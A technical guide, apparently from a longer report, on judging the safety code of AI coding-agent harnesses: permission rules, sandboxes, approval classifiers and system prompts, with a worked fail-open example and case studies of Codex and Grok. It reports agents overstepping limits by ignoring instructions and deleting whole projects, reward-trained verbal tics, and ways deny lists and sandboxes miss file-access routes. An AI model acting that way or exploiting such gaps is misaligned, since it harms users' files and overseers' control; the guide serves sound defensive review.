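| Control | Where it runs | Status | Can outsiders see the code? | Conclusion blocked |
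|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and shell-command checks | User's machine | Active by default | Yes | "The checks stop every dangerous command" |
| Sandbox | User's machine | Optional | Yes | "Claude Code isolates every user's commands" |
| Auto-mode classifier | Client sends the request; a server runs the model | Optional; behind remote flags; in preview | Partly; the prompt templates and model are missing | "Only Anthropic's staff had a model checking commands" |
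| Response to a failed classifier request | User's machine | Behind a remote flag; refuses by default | Yes, but not the live value | "The classifier always fails closed" |
| Semantic Bash matching | Staff build | Stub | No | "Staff were safer than customers" |
| Prompt-injection probe | Anthropic's servers | Server-side, in auto mode | No | "Nothing screens what the agent reads" |
| Administrator policies | Client enforces them | Optional | Yes, but not a customer's policy | "Every employee's copy behaves like a new installation" |
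| Trained refusals | Inside the model | No harness code | No | "The agent would help with any harmful request" |

A "No" in the fourth column means the reviewer can't tell from the code how well the control works, or in some cases whether it works at all, so a "No" doesn't count in the developer's favour.

The table also rules out totals and rankings. A count of the safeguards in this snapshot would leave out the probe and the model's training, and a comparison with a count for Codex would partly reflect how much each company runs on its servers. A reviewer can still criticize code that is visible and active by default, and the permission rules are the natural place to start.

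## Reading tool permissions and sandbox code

It is usually quicker to find the code that carries out an action and work backwards than to start at the top of the permissions folder. The code that allows or blocks requested actions can run to thousands of lines, and a reviewer who starts with the rules may spend a day on them before learning which tools they apply to.

### Nine questions, in order

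The order matters, because a careful rule is worth little if half the tools never reach it.

1. *Where does model output become an action?* Search for the calls that start a process, write a file or open a network connection, then follow each one back to the code that parses the model's reply. Mini-SWE-Agent, the 100-line research agent, sends everything through one shell call, so there is only one route to read. Claude Code's March 2026 snapshot has 43 tools, each with its own permission check, and takes far longer. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to securing Claude Code, suggests walking a call through the layers to explain an unexpected denial or, worse, an unexpected approval.

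2. *Does every tool pass the same gate?* Built-in tools, tools from external servers, hooks and plugins can each take a different path. Mistral Vibe applies the same permission check to external tools as to its own. Gaps between two gates are easy to miss, because each gate can look sound when read alone. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, classified fifteen ways for an agent to read a protected file in one deployment, mostly by reasoning from the rules and documentation, and found that neither the permission rules nor the sandbox covered five of them.

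3. *What is the default?* Find out what the code returns when no rule matches, since that result will govern most of the actions nobody thought about. Then find out who can change it. According to Soldani, a policy that an organisation imposes centrally is the only control in Claude Code that a user can't unset.

4. *Does a denial outrank an allowance?* The rule file alone doesn't settle this, so read the function that matches rules to actions. Claude Code applies denials first. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the last matching rule wins and the session's rules come after the user's, so a later permission can override an earlier denial. Also check whether anything can alter a command after its approval. Mistral Vibe's hooks can rewrite a command, but they run before the permission check, which therefore judges the rewritten version.

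5. *What happens when a check fails?* Look at every timeout, error handler and fallback value between the check and the action. Developers exercise these paths much less often than the normal ones, so mistakes can survive there for a long time.

6. *Do sub-agents and unattended runs get the same checks?* Codex's sub-agents inherit the parent's sandbox and rules, and Hermes gives a sub-agent only tools that its parent also has. In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so the code has to turn "ask" into something else. OpenCode turns it into a refusal. Soldani warns that Claude Code's scheduled routines run with every connected credential and that, where auto mode is available, a classifier approves their actions instead of a person.

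7. *How broad is an "always allow" grant?* Suppose a user approves one deletion and chooses "always allow". The grant might cover that exact command, deletions in that folder or every deletion, and it might last for the session or indefinitely. OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how many words identify a command. Approving one Git commit therefore gives the agent permission for Git commits, but not for everything else Git can do. (A language model generated the dictionary, so it deserves a spot check.) Mistral Vibe keeps these grants from one session to the next.

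8. *Does any limit survive approve-everything mode?* Look for checks that run before the code tests the mode, or that ignore it. Mistral Vibe's file-writing tool asks before it touches files that usually contain credentials, whichever profile the agent is using.

9. *Is the sandbox on by default?* Find the setting and its initial value, then find out what the harness does if the sandbox can't start. Some harnesses also let particular commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code has an escape hatch of this kind, so a reviewer should check who can authorise its use.

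### Tracing a permission function

The function below is invented but has the same parts as a real one. It receives a tool call and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask".

```python
 1  def decide(call, rules, mode, classifier):
 2      if matches(rules.deny, call):
 3          return "deny"
 4      if mode == "approve_everything":
 5          return "allow"
 6      if matches(rules.allow, call):
 7          return "allow"
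 8      if mode == "auto":
 9          try:
10              verdict = classifier.judge(call, timeout=10)
11          except Exception:
12              verdict = None
13          return "deny" if verdict == "block" else "allow"
14      return "ask"
```

Suppose the model requests a shell command that removes forty old log files. The user's rules deny any change to the backups folder and allow commands that only list files.

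The deletion doesn't touch the backups folder, so it passes the check on line 2. In approve-everything mode, line 5 lets it run immediately. In an ordinary mode, it doesn't match the rule for listing files, so the function reaches line 14 and the harness asks the user.

We can now answer three of the nine questions. Outside auto mode, the default is to ask. A denial overrides an allowance, because line 2 comes before line 6. The user's denials also apply in approve-everything mode, because line 2 comes before line 4. If a programmer moved lines 4 and 5 to the top while tidying the code, the rule protecting the backups would stop working in that mode, even though the rule file would not change.

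In auto mode, the function sends the deletion to the classifier. It returns "deny" if the classifier outputs "block" and "allow" if the classifier outputs "allow". Both results are correct, so a developer who tested only these two cases would be satisfied.

If the classifier's server is too overloaded to respond within ten seconds, the request times out and raises an error. Line 11 catches the error, and line 12 sets the verdict to `None`. Because `None` is not equal to "block", line 13 returns "allow". The function fails open, so the deletion goes ahead although nothing has reviewed it. The deletion also goes ahead if the classifier returns "BLOCK" in capitals, or a paragraph explaining why the command is dangerous.

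The repair changes one line:

```python
13          return "allow" if verdict == "allow" else "deny"
```

The function now fails closed, allowing the action only after an explicit approval. But an agent in auto mode can then do very little while the classifier is down. A developer might reasonably return "ask" when a person is at the keyboard and keep "deny" for unattended runs.

The reviewer still has to read the code that calls `decide`. If `matches` crashes on a badly written rule, `decide` returns nothing, and the outcome depends on the calling code. If that code blocks only "deny", it will also run commands marked "ask" without asking. Until the reviewer has traced the returned value to the point where the command runs, they can claim only that `decide` returns "allow" when the classifier times out.

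### Eleven harnesses in 2026

Barbaste and colleagues read the safety code of eleven harnesses, and their findings answer many of the nine questions. Their comparison is limited to structure because they did not run the harnesses on a common set of tasks.

Codex has four layers. The first is a set of rules written in Starlark, a small language that resembles Python. Each rule allows, forbids or requires approval for commands that begin with a given pattern, and its author can attach examples that it must and must not match. A rule that allows `git status` might list `git status --short` as a match and `git push` as a non-match. Codex runs these examples as tests when it loads the file, which may catch a rule that is broader than its author intended before it takes effect.

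Lifecycle hooks come next, followed by Guardian, a classifier that reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Guardian checks the exact action against a policy prompt and must answer in a strict format. Codex refuses the action if Guardian times out or returns a malformed answer. The last layer is an operating-system sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows. It keeps a few sensitive folders read-only, including the one that holds Git's history, even inside areas where the agent may write.

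Claude Code had three permission layers in March 2026: hooks, an approval classifier and a dialog with the user. After a certain number of refusals, it went back to asking the user. Its optional sandbox used the same operating-system tools as Codex's on Linux and macOS, so the main difference for a new user was whether the sandbox was on by default.

Gemini CLI relies more on permission modes. Plan mode limits the agent to read-only tools. The default mode requires the user to approve each tool call, auto-edit requires approval for shell commands but not file edits, and YOLO, which Google intends for scripted use, approves everything. Gemini CLI also has a sandbox with separate policies for different modes, and it removes credentials from a command's environment before running it. Barbaste and colleagues do not report whether the sandbox is on by default, though this matters more to most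 users than which operating systems it supports.

OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents, combines several risk analyzers. One uses the agent's own rating of its action's risk, which is weak evidence if hostile text has already misled the agent. Another sends the action to an outside service, and two more apply fixed rules, including one for catastrophic deletions. OpenHands uses the highest risk rating, so a fixed rule can overrule an agent that rates its action as harmless. If an analyzer fails, OpenHands treats its rating as high. This default is safe only if the user's confirmation policy acts on high ratings, and one of the policies never requires confirmation.

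Even in approve-everything mode, Hermes blocks commands that match any of twelve patterns, which cover actions such as wiping a disk. It reads the setting for that mode only once, at startup, so that a malicious skill can't switch it on during a session. Another 47 patterns flag dangerous commands. Hermes skips these when it runs commands in a container, unless the container can reach a folder on the user's machine. This exception is sensible because a container offers little protection to a folder it shares with the host.

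By default, OpenCode runs actions inside the project folder without asking, except when the agent tries to read a credentials file or seems stuck in a loop. It also asks before the agent accesses paths outside the project, which it detects by parsing each shell command to work out which paths the command affects. It has no sandbox to catch a command that it parses wrongly.

The table shows defaults, isolation and failure behaviour for all eleven. "Unknown" means that Barbaste and colleagues do not describe the behaviour.

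| Harness and snapshot | Default for an ordinary action | Isolation | When a check fails or nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Asks before most commands | Optional OS sandbox | Refuses if a background sub-agent would need to ask |
| Codex, July 2026 | Rules allow, ask or forbid | OS sandbox | Refuses if Guardian times out or gives a malformed answer |
| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | Asks about each tool call | OS sandbox or container; default setting unknown | Unknown |
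| Mistral Vibe, July 2026 | Asks, except about common read-only commands | None | Unknown |
| OpenHands, July 2026 | Depends on the confirmation policy | Container or remote workspace | Rates the action as high-risk |
| Hermes, July 2026 | Checks commands against dangerous patterns | None locally; optional containers and remote machines | Unknown |
| OpenCode, July 2026 | Runs it inside the project | None | Refuses in unattended runs |
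| Pi, July 2026 | Runs it | None built in | Has no built-in check on tool calls |
| Aider, May 2026 | Offers confirmation prompts | None | Unknown |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, July 2026 | Runs it; confirmation is optional | Optional container or OS sandbox | Stops after repeated malformed replies |
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Checks what the connection may do | None | Unknown |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the tools because they serve different purposes. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that hands coding tasks to other agents, and Mini-SWE-Agent is a baseline for research. The Claude Code row is also several months older than most of the others, and Anthropic has since changed the tool's default permission mode.

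### What the comparison supports

Specific checks are good evidence of the threats a developer had in mind. Hermes reads a setting only once, at startup, which suggests its developer had considered that something might change it later. alex000kim, a programmer who read the Claude Code snapshot on the day it leaked, counted 23 numbered security checks on shell commands. They include a list of 18 blocked commands specific to Zsh, a common shell. Another check deals with a flaw that came up in a review through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with outside security researchers. That check is also modest evidence about practice, since it shows that at least one outside finding led to a change in the code.

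The code also shows where developers put their effort. A sandbox for several operating systems takes thousands of lines, and Codex includes its own copy of the Linux isolation tool. Hermes and OpenCode are also very large, at roughly 640,000 and 580,000 lines, but neither has its own operating-system isolation. Hermes's developers focused on scanning files, skills and tool descriptions for hostile instructions, and OpenCode's focused on parsing commands. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that building a sandbox is a choice rather than a consequence of program size, contrary to what their April edition suggested.

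The amount of code is a poor measure of protection. Gemini CLI covers the same three operating systems as Codex with much less code, because it reuses programs that the systems already provide. That may have been good engineering, but a reviewer who compared line counts would mark Google down for it.

Long lists of rules are just as misleading. Roy kept a deny list for five weeks to protect one directory and one file. Over four revisions, it grew from 14 rules to 488, then 540, 556 and 586. The last revision added no new commands. It fixed an oversight by blocking fifteen commands for the file that had been blocked only for the directory. Someone who reviewed the list just before that revision might well have been impressed by its 556 rules.

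Counting refusals doesn't help much in judging a developer's safety practice either. Roy's records show 64 denials over seven weeks of ordinary work. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands and only one of them contained something the rules guarded, so the harness refused the harmless commands too. A high count can mean that the controls are catching a lot, that they are blocking harmless commands, or that the agent keeps retrying.

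Reading the permission code can therefore show fairly conclusively that a control fails, at least on a particular path, as in the invented function, but it can't show that the controls work. A reviewer who finds no faults after a careful search should report what the search covered.

A missing control may be reasonable for some users. Barbaste and colleagues consider Mini-SWE-Agent's limits on steps, cost and time sufficient for running benchmarks but inadequate for production. They also find Aider's light controls defensible for developers who trust their own setup. The reviewer should check that the developer presents the product to those users, since otherwise almost any omission could be excused. OpenCode's design is harder to excuse because it is a widely used coding agent with a permissive default and no sandbox. Its developers may be reconsidering, as the source code also contains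 a newer permission engine that denies by default.

### Pi's case against a built-in sandbox

Pi goes further than OpenCode and has no approval system for tool calls. Its developer defends this choice in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025). He argues that an agent which can read private data, run code and use the network can always leak that data. Cutting off the network would prevent this, but would also make the agent mostly useless. Zechner therefore regards the safeguards in other coding agents as "mostly security theater". He says everybody turns them off to get work done, so Pi might as well make approving everything the default and only option. Users who are uncomfortable with that can run Pi in a container or choose another tool.

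According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers run agents with automatic approval. Willison calls this mode dangerous but also key to the most productive results, because constant prompts make agents much less effective. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of prompts, so prompts may provide less safety than they seem to.

Pi's current documentation is more careful than Zechner's post. Pi's security page tells users to treat the model's commands as untrusted, and says that running all of Pi inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox is usually the strongest practical option. It also says that Pi's "project trust" prompt, which controls whether a folder's extensions load, does not limit what the agent's tools can do afterwards. The page even documents one setting that Pi reads before the user has answered that prompt, which a developer who wanted to hide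 a lack of care would probably not disclose.

The main weakness of Zechner's argument is that it is mostly about attackers, whereas agents also make ordinary mistakes. A rule that a determined attacker could defeat may still stop a model from deleting the wrong folder. Hermes's twelve fixed patterns are a simple example of such a rule, and they hardly interrupt anyone's work.

Leaving isolation to the user also means that many users will have none, because setting up a container takes effort and people who don't read the security page won't know they need one. Even users willing to set one up can have trouble. In *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, ptgamr likes Pi's flexibility but points out that a container becomes awkward when the project itself depends on Docker or on other services running on the host. ptgamr's solution is to add back the controls that Pi leaves out.

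Pi's developers also worry that users would misunderstand a partial sandbox. According to Pi's guide to isolation, if only the tools run in isolation, Pi itself and some extension tools remain unconstrained. But any sandbox that a harness puts around its commands has this limit to some degree, and developers can prevent misunderstanding by stating clearly what the sandbox covers. Codex's sandbox uses operating-system isolation, the kind of protection Pi recommends, so the disagreement is largely about who should set it up. Willison (2026) has explored a middle course, an external sandbox that runs the agent's code in a separate environment to guard against both mistakes and hostile instructions.

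Pi's position is reasonable for experienced programmers who already work in containers and much weaker for everyone else, so a reviewer can fairly criticise the default. But the missing sandbox is poor evidence that Pi's developers don't care about safety, because they explain the risk and tell users how to reduce it.

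## Reading system prompts

The system prompt records what the developer would like an agent to do, while permission code limits its actions. Prompts are in plain English, so outsiders can quote them without reading code, and one strange line can attract more attention than a thousand lines of permission checks. Many lines in a prompt have nothing to do with safety, so it helps to sort them before drawing conclusions.

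### Sorting the lines

Most lines in a typical system prompt fall into five kinds. The examples in the table come from prompts that Barbaste and colleagues read in the eleven harnesses they studied, and from prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat applications. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares two of the Anthropic prompts.

| Kind of line | Example | What it can show |
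|---|---|---|
| Product fact | Opus 4.7's prompt lists agents for browsing, spreadsheets and slides | What the product offered on that date |
| Style | Claude Code should use emojis only if the user asks for them | The developer's taste |
| Safety rule | OpenCode should never commit changes unless the user asks | What the developer wanted the agent to avoid |
| Patch for an observed fault | Mistral Vibe's April 2026 prompt opened with a warning that users found the model too verbose | Somebody had noticed the fault |
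| Description of a control | OpenCode's edit tool returns an error if the agent hasn't read the file | The code may contain such a control |

Some lines are hard to classify. Opus 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president, which Willison explains was a patch, though it looks like a plain fact. Without it, the model would say that Trump was not president, because of its knowledge cut-off (the date up to which its information is reliable) combined with its information about his false claim to have won the 2020 election.

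Developers seldom explain the patches they make to system prompts, but code comments sometimes give the reason. Hermes sends GPT, Gemini, Grok and several other model families extra instructions about using tools, but never sends them to Claude. Comments beside these instructions cite failures that its developers had seen in particular models. OpenCode chooses one of nine base prompts according to the model's name. Its default prompt requires answers of fewer than four lines, but its Claude prompt doesn't. A reviewer who quotes "the OpenCode prompt" should therefore say which model it was for.

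A rule's value as evidence also depends on whom it protects. By September 2026, Anthropic's prompt for its Fable 5.1 model had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics and drawing well-known characters. That section protects copyright owners and Anthropic itself, so it is poor evidence of care for users' files.

### Checking whether code enforces a rule

For each safety rule, the reviewer should find the action it governs and trace that action to the point where it runs, just as with a permission rule. For example, the description that the model receives for OpenCode's edit tool includes the sentence "This tool will error if you attempt an edit without reading the file", but Barbaste and colleagues found nothing in the tool's source that tracks which files the agent has read. A reviewer who relied on the description would have credited OpenCode with a control it doesn't have.

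Two harnesses can also handle the same rule differently. Claude Code's March snapshot contained an instruction never to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures. Hermes has a similar instruction against invented output, but backs it with a guard in its code, which runs when the agent tries to finish. According to Barbaste and colleagues, no other harness in their study does this.

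Six of the harnesses instruct the model not to do more than the user asked, for example by tidying other code. A permission rule can't distinguish a necessary edit from an unnecessary one, so a written instruction may be the best available safeguard. But ordinary code can block commits, deletions and network connections, so a reviewer can fairly ask why a developer protects against one of these only with a sentence in the prompt.

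Capital letters and headings in a prompt show what the developer worried about, but they don't enforce the instructions. Mistral Vibe's newer prompt ranks its sources of instructions in seven levels, with text from outside at the bottom, and labels some instructions "not overridable". This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but it works only if the model follows the ranking.

### How reliably models follow written rules

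Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context when the harness shortened a long session. (Some reports involve both.)

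One agent explained its lapse by saying that it gets focused on the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules". That explanation is also model output, so it may not give the real cause. Another agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. The instructions that dropped out of context are a separate problem because, as the researchers point out, a better model can't obey a rule it no longer receives. This mainly affects instructions given during the conversation, since a harness normally sends the system prompt with every request.

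These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents disobey instructions, because people are more likely to report a session in which an agent wiped a folder than the hundreds in which it followed the rules. Most of these instructions also came from users rather than from the developer's system prompt.

Zhong and colleagues also found failures of enforced guardrails in 147 reports, compared with 56 in which the model did not follow instructions. This difference does not show that written instructions are safer, because a guardrail usually matters only after the model has proposed something harmful, so a report of a guardrail failure often describes a model failure as well. Many of the guardrail failures were also gaps in coverage, such as a rule that applied to the built-in file tools but not to shell commands.

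A permission rule may be badly written, but a reviewer can look for gaps in it by reading the code. The reviewer has no equivalent way to tell which requests will make a model fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. This is the main reason a prompt rule is weaker evidence of protection than a permission rule.

Prompts do have the advantage of generality. A model that follows an instruction not to delete anything should avoid every deletion command, whereas a filter that looks for particular commands will miss others. Models can also follow a prompt very closely. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports making the same request and getting the axolotl offer in almost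 the same words. This was a single attempt using a request copied from the prompt itself, so it was a very easy test of whether the model follows its prompt.

### Comparing versions of a prompt

The simplest comparison uses a diff, a list of the text added and removed between two versions. Willison turned Anthropic's published prompts into a Git history, with each version backdated to its publication, so that anyone can see what changed between two models or between two prompts for the same model. He also has one of OpenAI's models summarise each diff, partly because it is cheap but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. He gives the model both full prompts as well as the diff, so that it can check whether text that looks new was already in the older prompt.

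A reviewer should compare prompts for the same product, note whether the model changed at the same time, and check whether text that seems to have been removed has only moved. The last check is easy to get wrong, as the rules about abusive users show. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to end an abusive conversation after one warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention ending conversations, and the automated summary described the new text as "replacing" the old procedure. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a procedure for ending conversations and attributed it to a block of instructions that Anthropic adds separately and doesn't publish. The model's account of its own prompt may be unreliable, but it is reason enough not to claim that Anthropic abolished the rule.

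Even a deletion from the whole prompt can have several explanations. Opus 4.6's prompt banned "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Opus 4.7's did not. Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. Fable 5.1's prompt then added the same ban, so a fault that seems to have gone away in one model can justify a patch in another.

The rule against unrequested commits is a more important case. In April 2026, every prompt in Barbaste and colleagues' study that mentioned Git forbade the agent to commit changes on its own initiative. By July, Mistral had replaced the rule in Vibe with instructions on how to commit, and the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in Codex no longer contained the word "commit". Barbaste and colleagues think policy is moving more widely from prompt text into configuration, where the harness can enforce it. If they are right, a deleted rule may mean stronger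 protection.

The details they give only partly support this. They write in one place that Codex replaced its commit rule with feature flags, but in another that the relevant flag covered only how Codex credited commits, and that OpenAI had retired the flag by July. Mistral's changelog describes its change as a loosening, and the rule was replaced with other text. Neither example shows an enforced rule replacing a written one.

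Codex may still have had a better safeguard all along. Its sandbox keeps the folder that holds Git's history read-only, and a commit has to write to that folder, so with the sandbox on, an unrequested commit should fail unless something allows the command to run outside it. A reviewer who read only the prompt would report a lost protection, even though the sandbox code suggests that little had changed.

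A missing rule calls for the same caution when no earlier version of the prompt included it. Pi's whole system prompt is 30 or 40 lines long and leaves nearly all policy to the user's own files. If it lacks a particular safety rule, that follows from this design and is almost no evidence of whether Pi's developers had considered the danger.

The date of a system prompt matters as much as its wording. In the March snapshot of Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues found word limits on the model's messages that applied only in builds for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic shipped similar limits to the public on April 16. It withdrew them on April 20, after ablation (removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each) showed that they lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%. The claim that Claude Code limits message length only for staff was therefore accurate in March but wrong from April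 16 to April 20.

The episode is also evidence about Anthropic's practice. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that several weeks of internal testing missed the problem, and promises a broad set of evaluations for every later change to the prompt. The promise doesn't show that those evaluations were run, but a reviewer can ask for records of them.

### Codex and the goblins

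In April 2026, OpenAI posted the Codex harness on GitHub, including the instructions for GPT-5.5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026) reported that the instructions ran to more than 3,500 words and twice prohibited the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The prompts for earlier models had no such line, which suggested that the problem was new.

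OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a different history. The company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

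The habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality ChatGPT then offered. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. Its system prompt called for playful language, but the prompt wasn't the whole cause. During training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. When its researchers compared answers to the same problems, the reward favoured those with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

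This still didn't explain why goblins appeared for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the training runs and found that mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. Its explanation is that the model's own answers, some of which mentioned creatures, went back into later training data and made the habit more common each time.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added the prohibition to the prompt.

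The line therefore showed that somebody at OpenAI had noticed a fault. Its list of creatures was also informative, because OpenAI had found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tics. But the line did not indicate the cause, which lay in training. It also appeared about five months after OpenAI had first measured the habit, so the date of a patch shows only the latest date by which the developer knew of the fault.

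OpenAI is the only source for most of this history, but its account is specific and unflattering. It describes a reward with unintended effects that took months to trace. The same kind of training error that reinforced one silly word could reinforce something harmful, so the investigation is better evidence about OpenAI's safety practice than the prohibition is.

### Grok's published prompts

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed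 an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever changed the prompt bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised additional checks and a team to monitor around the clock for bad answers. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

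In early July, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI compared Grok's new system prompt with the version from two months before. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier version warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the new one told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". xAI had also added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims as long as Grok could substantiate them. On July 8, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler".

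Two days later, Willison's best guess was that these published lines were the root cause. The guess was reasonable, since the timing fitted and the lines looked provocative. xAI seems to have suspected something similar, because it removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that on July 12 xAI blamed different text, a set of outdated instructions that a code update had added on the night of July 7 and that stayed live for 16 hours. xAI had run ablations to find the lines responsible, and named three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo any hatred already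 in a thread.

Anyone sorting the prompt would have put the last two under "style", so a reviewer can't ignore the style lines altogether, particularly if the agent reads text from strangers.

Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* records that the line about causing offence never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. He concluded that xAI was updating the public repository by hand, and suggested automating updates whenever a new prompt went live. The public history was genuine but omitted some text, including the text that xAI held responsible.

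Willison quotes a further objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that the prompt alone was not to blame because a small change to it would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, xAI's training had left Grok with weaker defences, which the prompt exposed. xAI's ablations don't settle this, because they compared versions of the prompt rather than different models, and a prompt change can trigger a failure that better training would have prevented.

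### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after the antisemitic replies. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The visible reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel".

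Willison found no instruction telling Grok 4 to consult Musk's views. When asked for its system prompt, Grok 4 produced text that called for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Neither that text nor the model's copy of the search tool instructions mentioned Musk. Because both copies came from the model, they didn't prove what xAI had written. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. He guessed that Grok 4 looked to Musk when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

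The variations fitted this guess. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok exceeded the one-word limit with a long answer that included a table of arguments on each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok searched for Musk's views on abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

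xAI soon confirmed much of this. By July 13, it had added a note to the prompt that described reliance on its developers' public statements as undesirable and promised "a fix to the underlying model". On July 15, xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. A new line in the prompt required independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

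xAI wrote another patch for a related fault. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The new instruction told it not to search for information about its own identity, and xAI later appended the words "even when asked". The extra words suggest that the first wording hadn't been enough, though xAI may simply have been careful.

Musk's name was missing from the known prompt while the model was consulting him, and xAI added it when trying to make the model stop. A reviewer who searched the prompt for "Musk" on July 11 would have found nothing and might have dismissed the reports. Someone who ran the same search a week later, without knowing the history, might have suspected xAI of arranging the behaviour. Neither search could have found the cause, which, according to xAI, was the model's own inference.

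## Commit history, security advisories and automated scans

A claim about a developer's practice needs evidence of routine work, such as tests, code reviews, fixes and replies to people who report flaws. A public repository preserves much of this evidence, but outsiders have only fragments of it for a closed product like Claude Code.

### Tests, reviews and fixes

Almost any test suite will verify that an allowed command runs and a forbidden one doesn't, so the reviewer should look for tests that simulate a broken check, such as a classifier that times out or a badly written rule. Such a test would have caught the fault in the invented `decide` function, which allowed an action whenever its classifier failed to answer. The reviewer should also confirm that the tests run on every change and that a failure prevents the change from being merged.

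Shipped code rarely shows whether a developer has written tests. A source map covers the files that went into the program, and those normally exclude tests. The absence of tests from the Claude Code snapshot is therefore no evidence that Anthropic lacks them.

Reviews are easier to see because the GitHub page for a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, shows who commented on the change and who merged it into the project. Thompson (2017) studied a broad sample of GitHub projects in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*. Ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 1.70% more security bugs, after controlling for project size, age, popularity and several other factors. The number of review comments per pull request had no detectable relationship with security bugs.

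That is a small effect, and the measure is crude. Thompson points out that a colleague who approves a change without reading it still counts as a reviewer, and some reviews happen where outsiders can't see them. Thompson also compared projects before and after they adopted code review, and found that it may reduce security issues in projects already prone to them. An outside assessor can fairly criticise a developer who regularly merges changes to permission code with no visible review, provided that the reviews aren't happening in private, but a perfect record of approvals is much weaker evidence in the developer's favour.

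After fixing a flaw, a careful developer adds a regression test, which fails if the flaw comes back. The reviewer should check what the test covers. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes an agent framework whose developers added a check to two places that loaded tools, but missed a third that did the same job. The third later received its own CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A test that only repeated the reported attack would have passed while the third place was still unprotected. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole trust boundary, meaning every route by which untrusted material can reach a sensitive operation.

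### What the security policy leaves out

Developers use a security policy to tell researchers where to send reports, and sometimes which reports they won't treat as vulnerabilities. OpenAI added a 13-line policy to the Codex repository in a commit titled *docs: add codex security policy*. The policy directs researchers to Bugcrowd, a service that manages vulnerability reports for companies.

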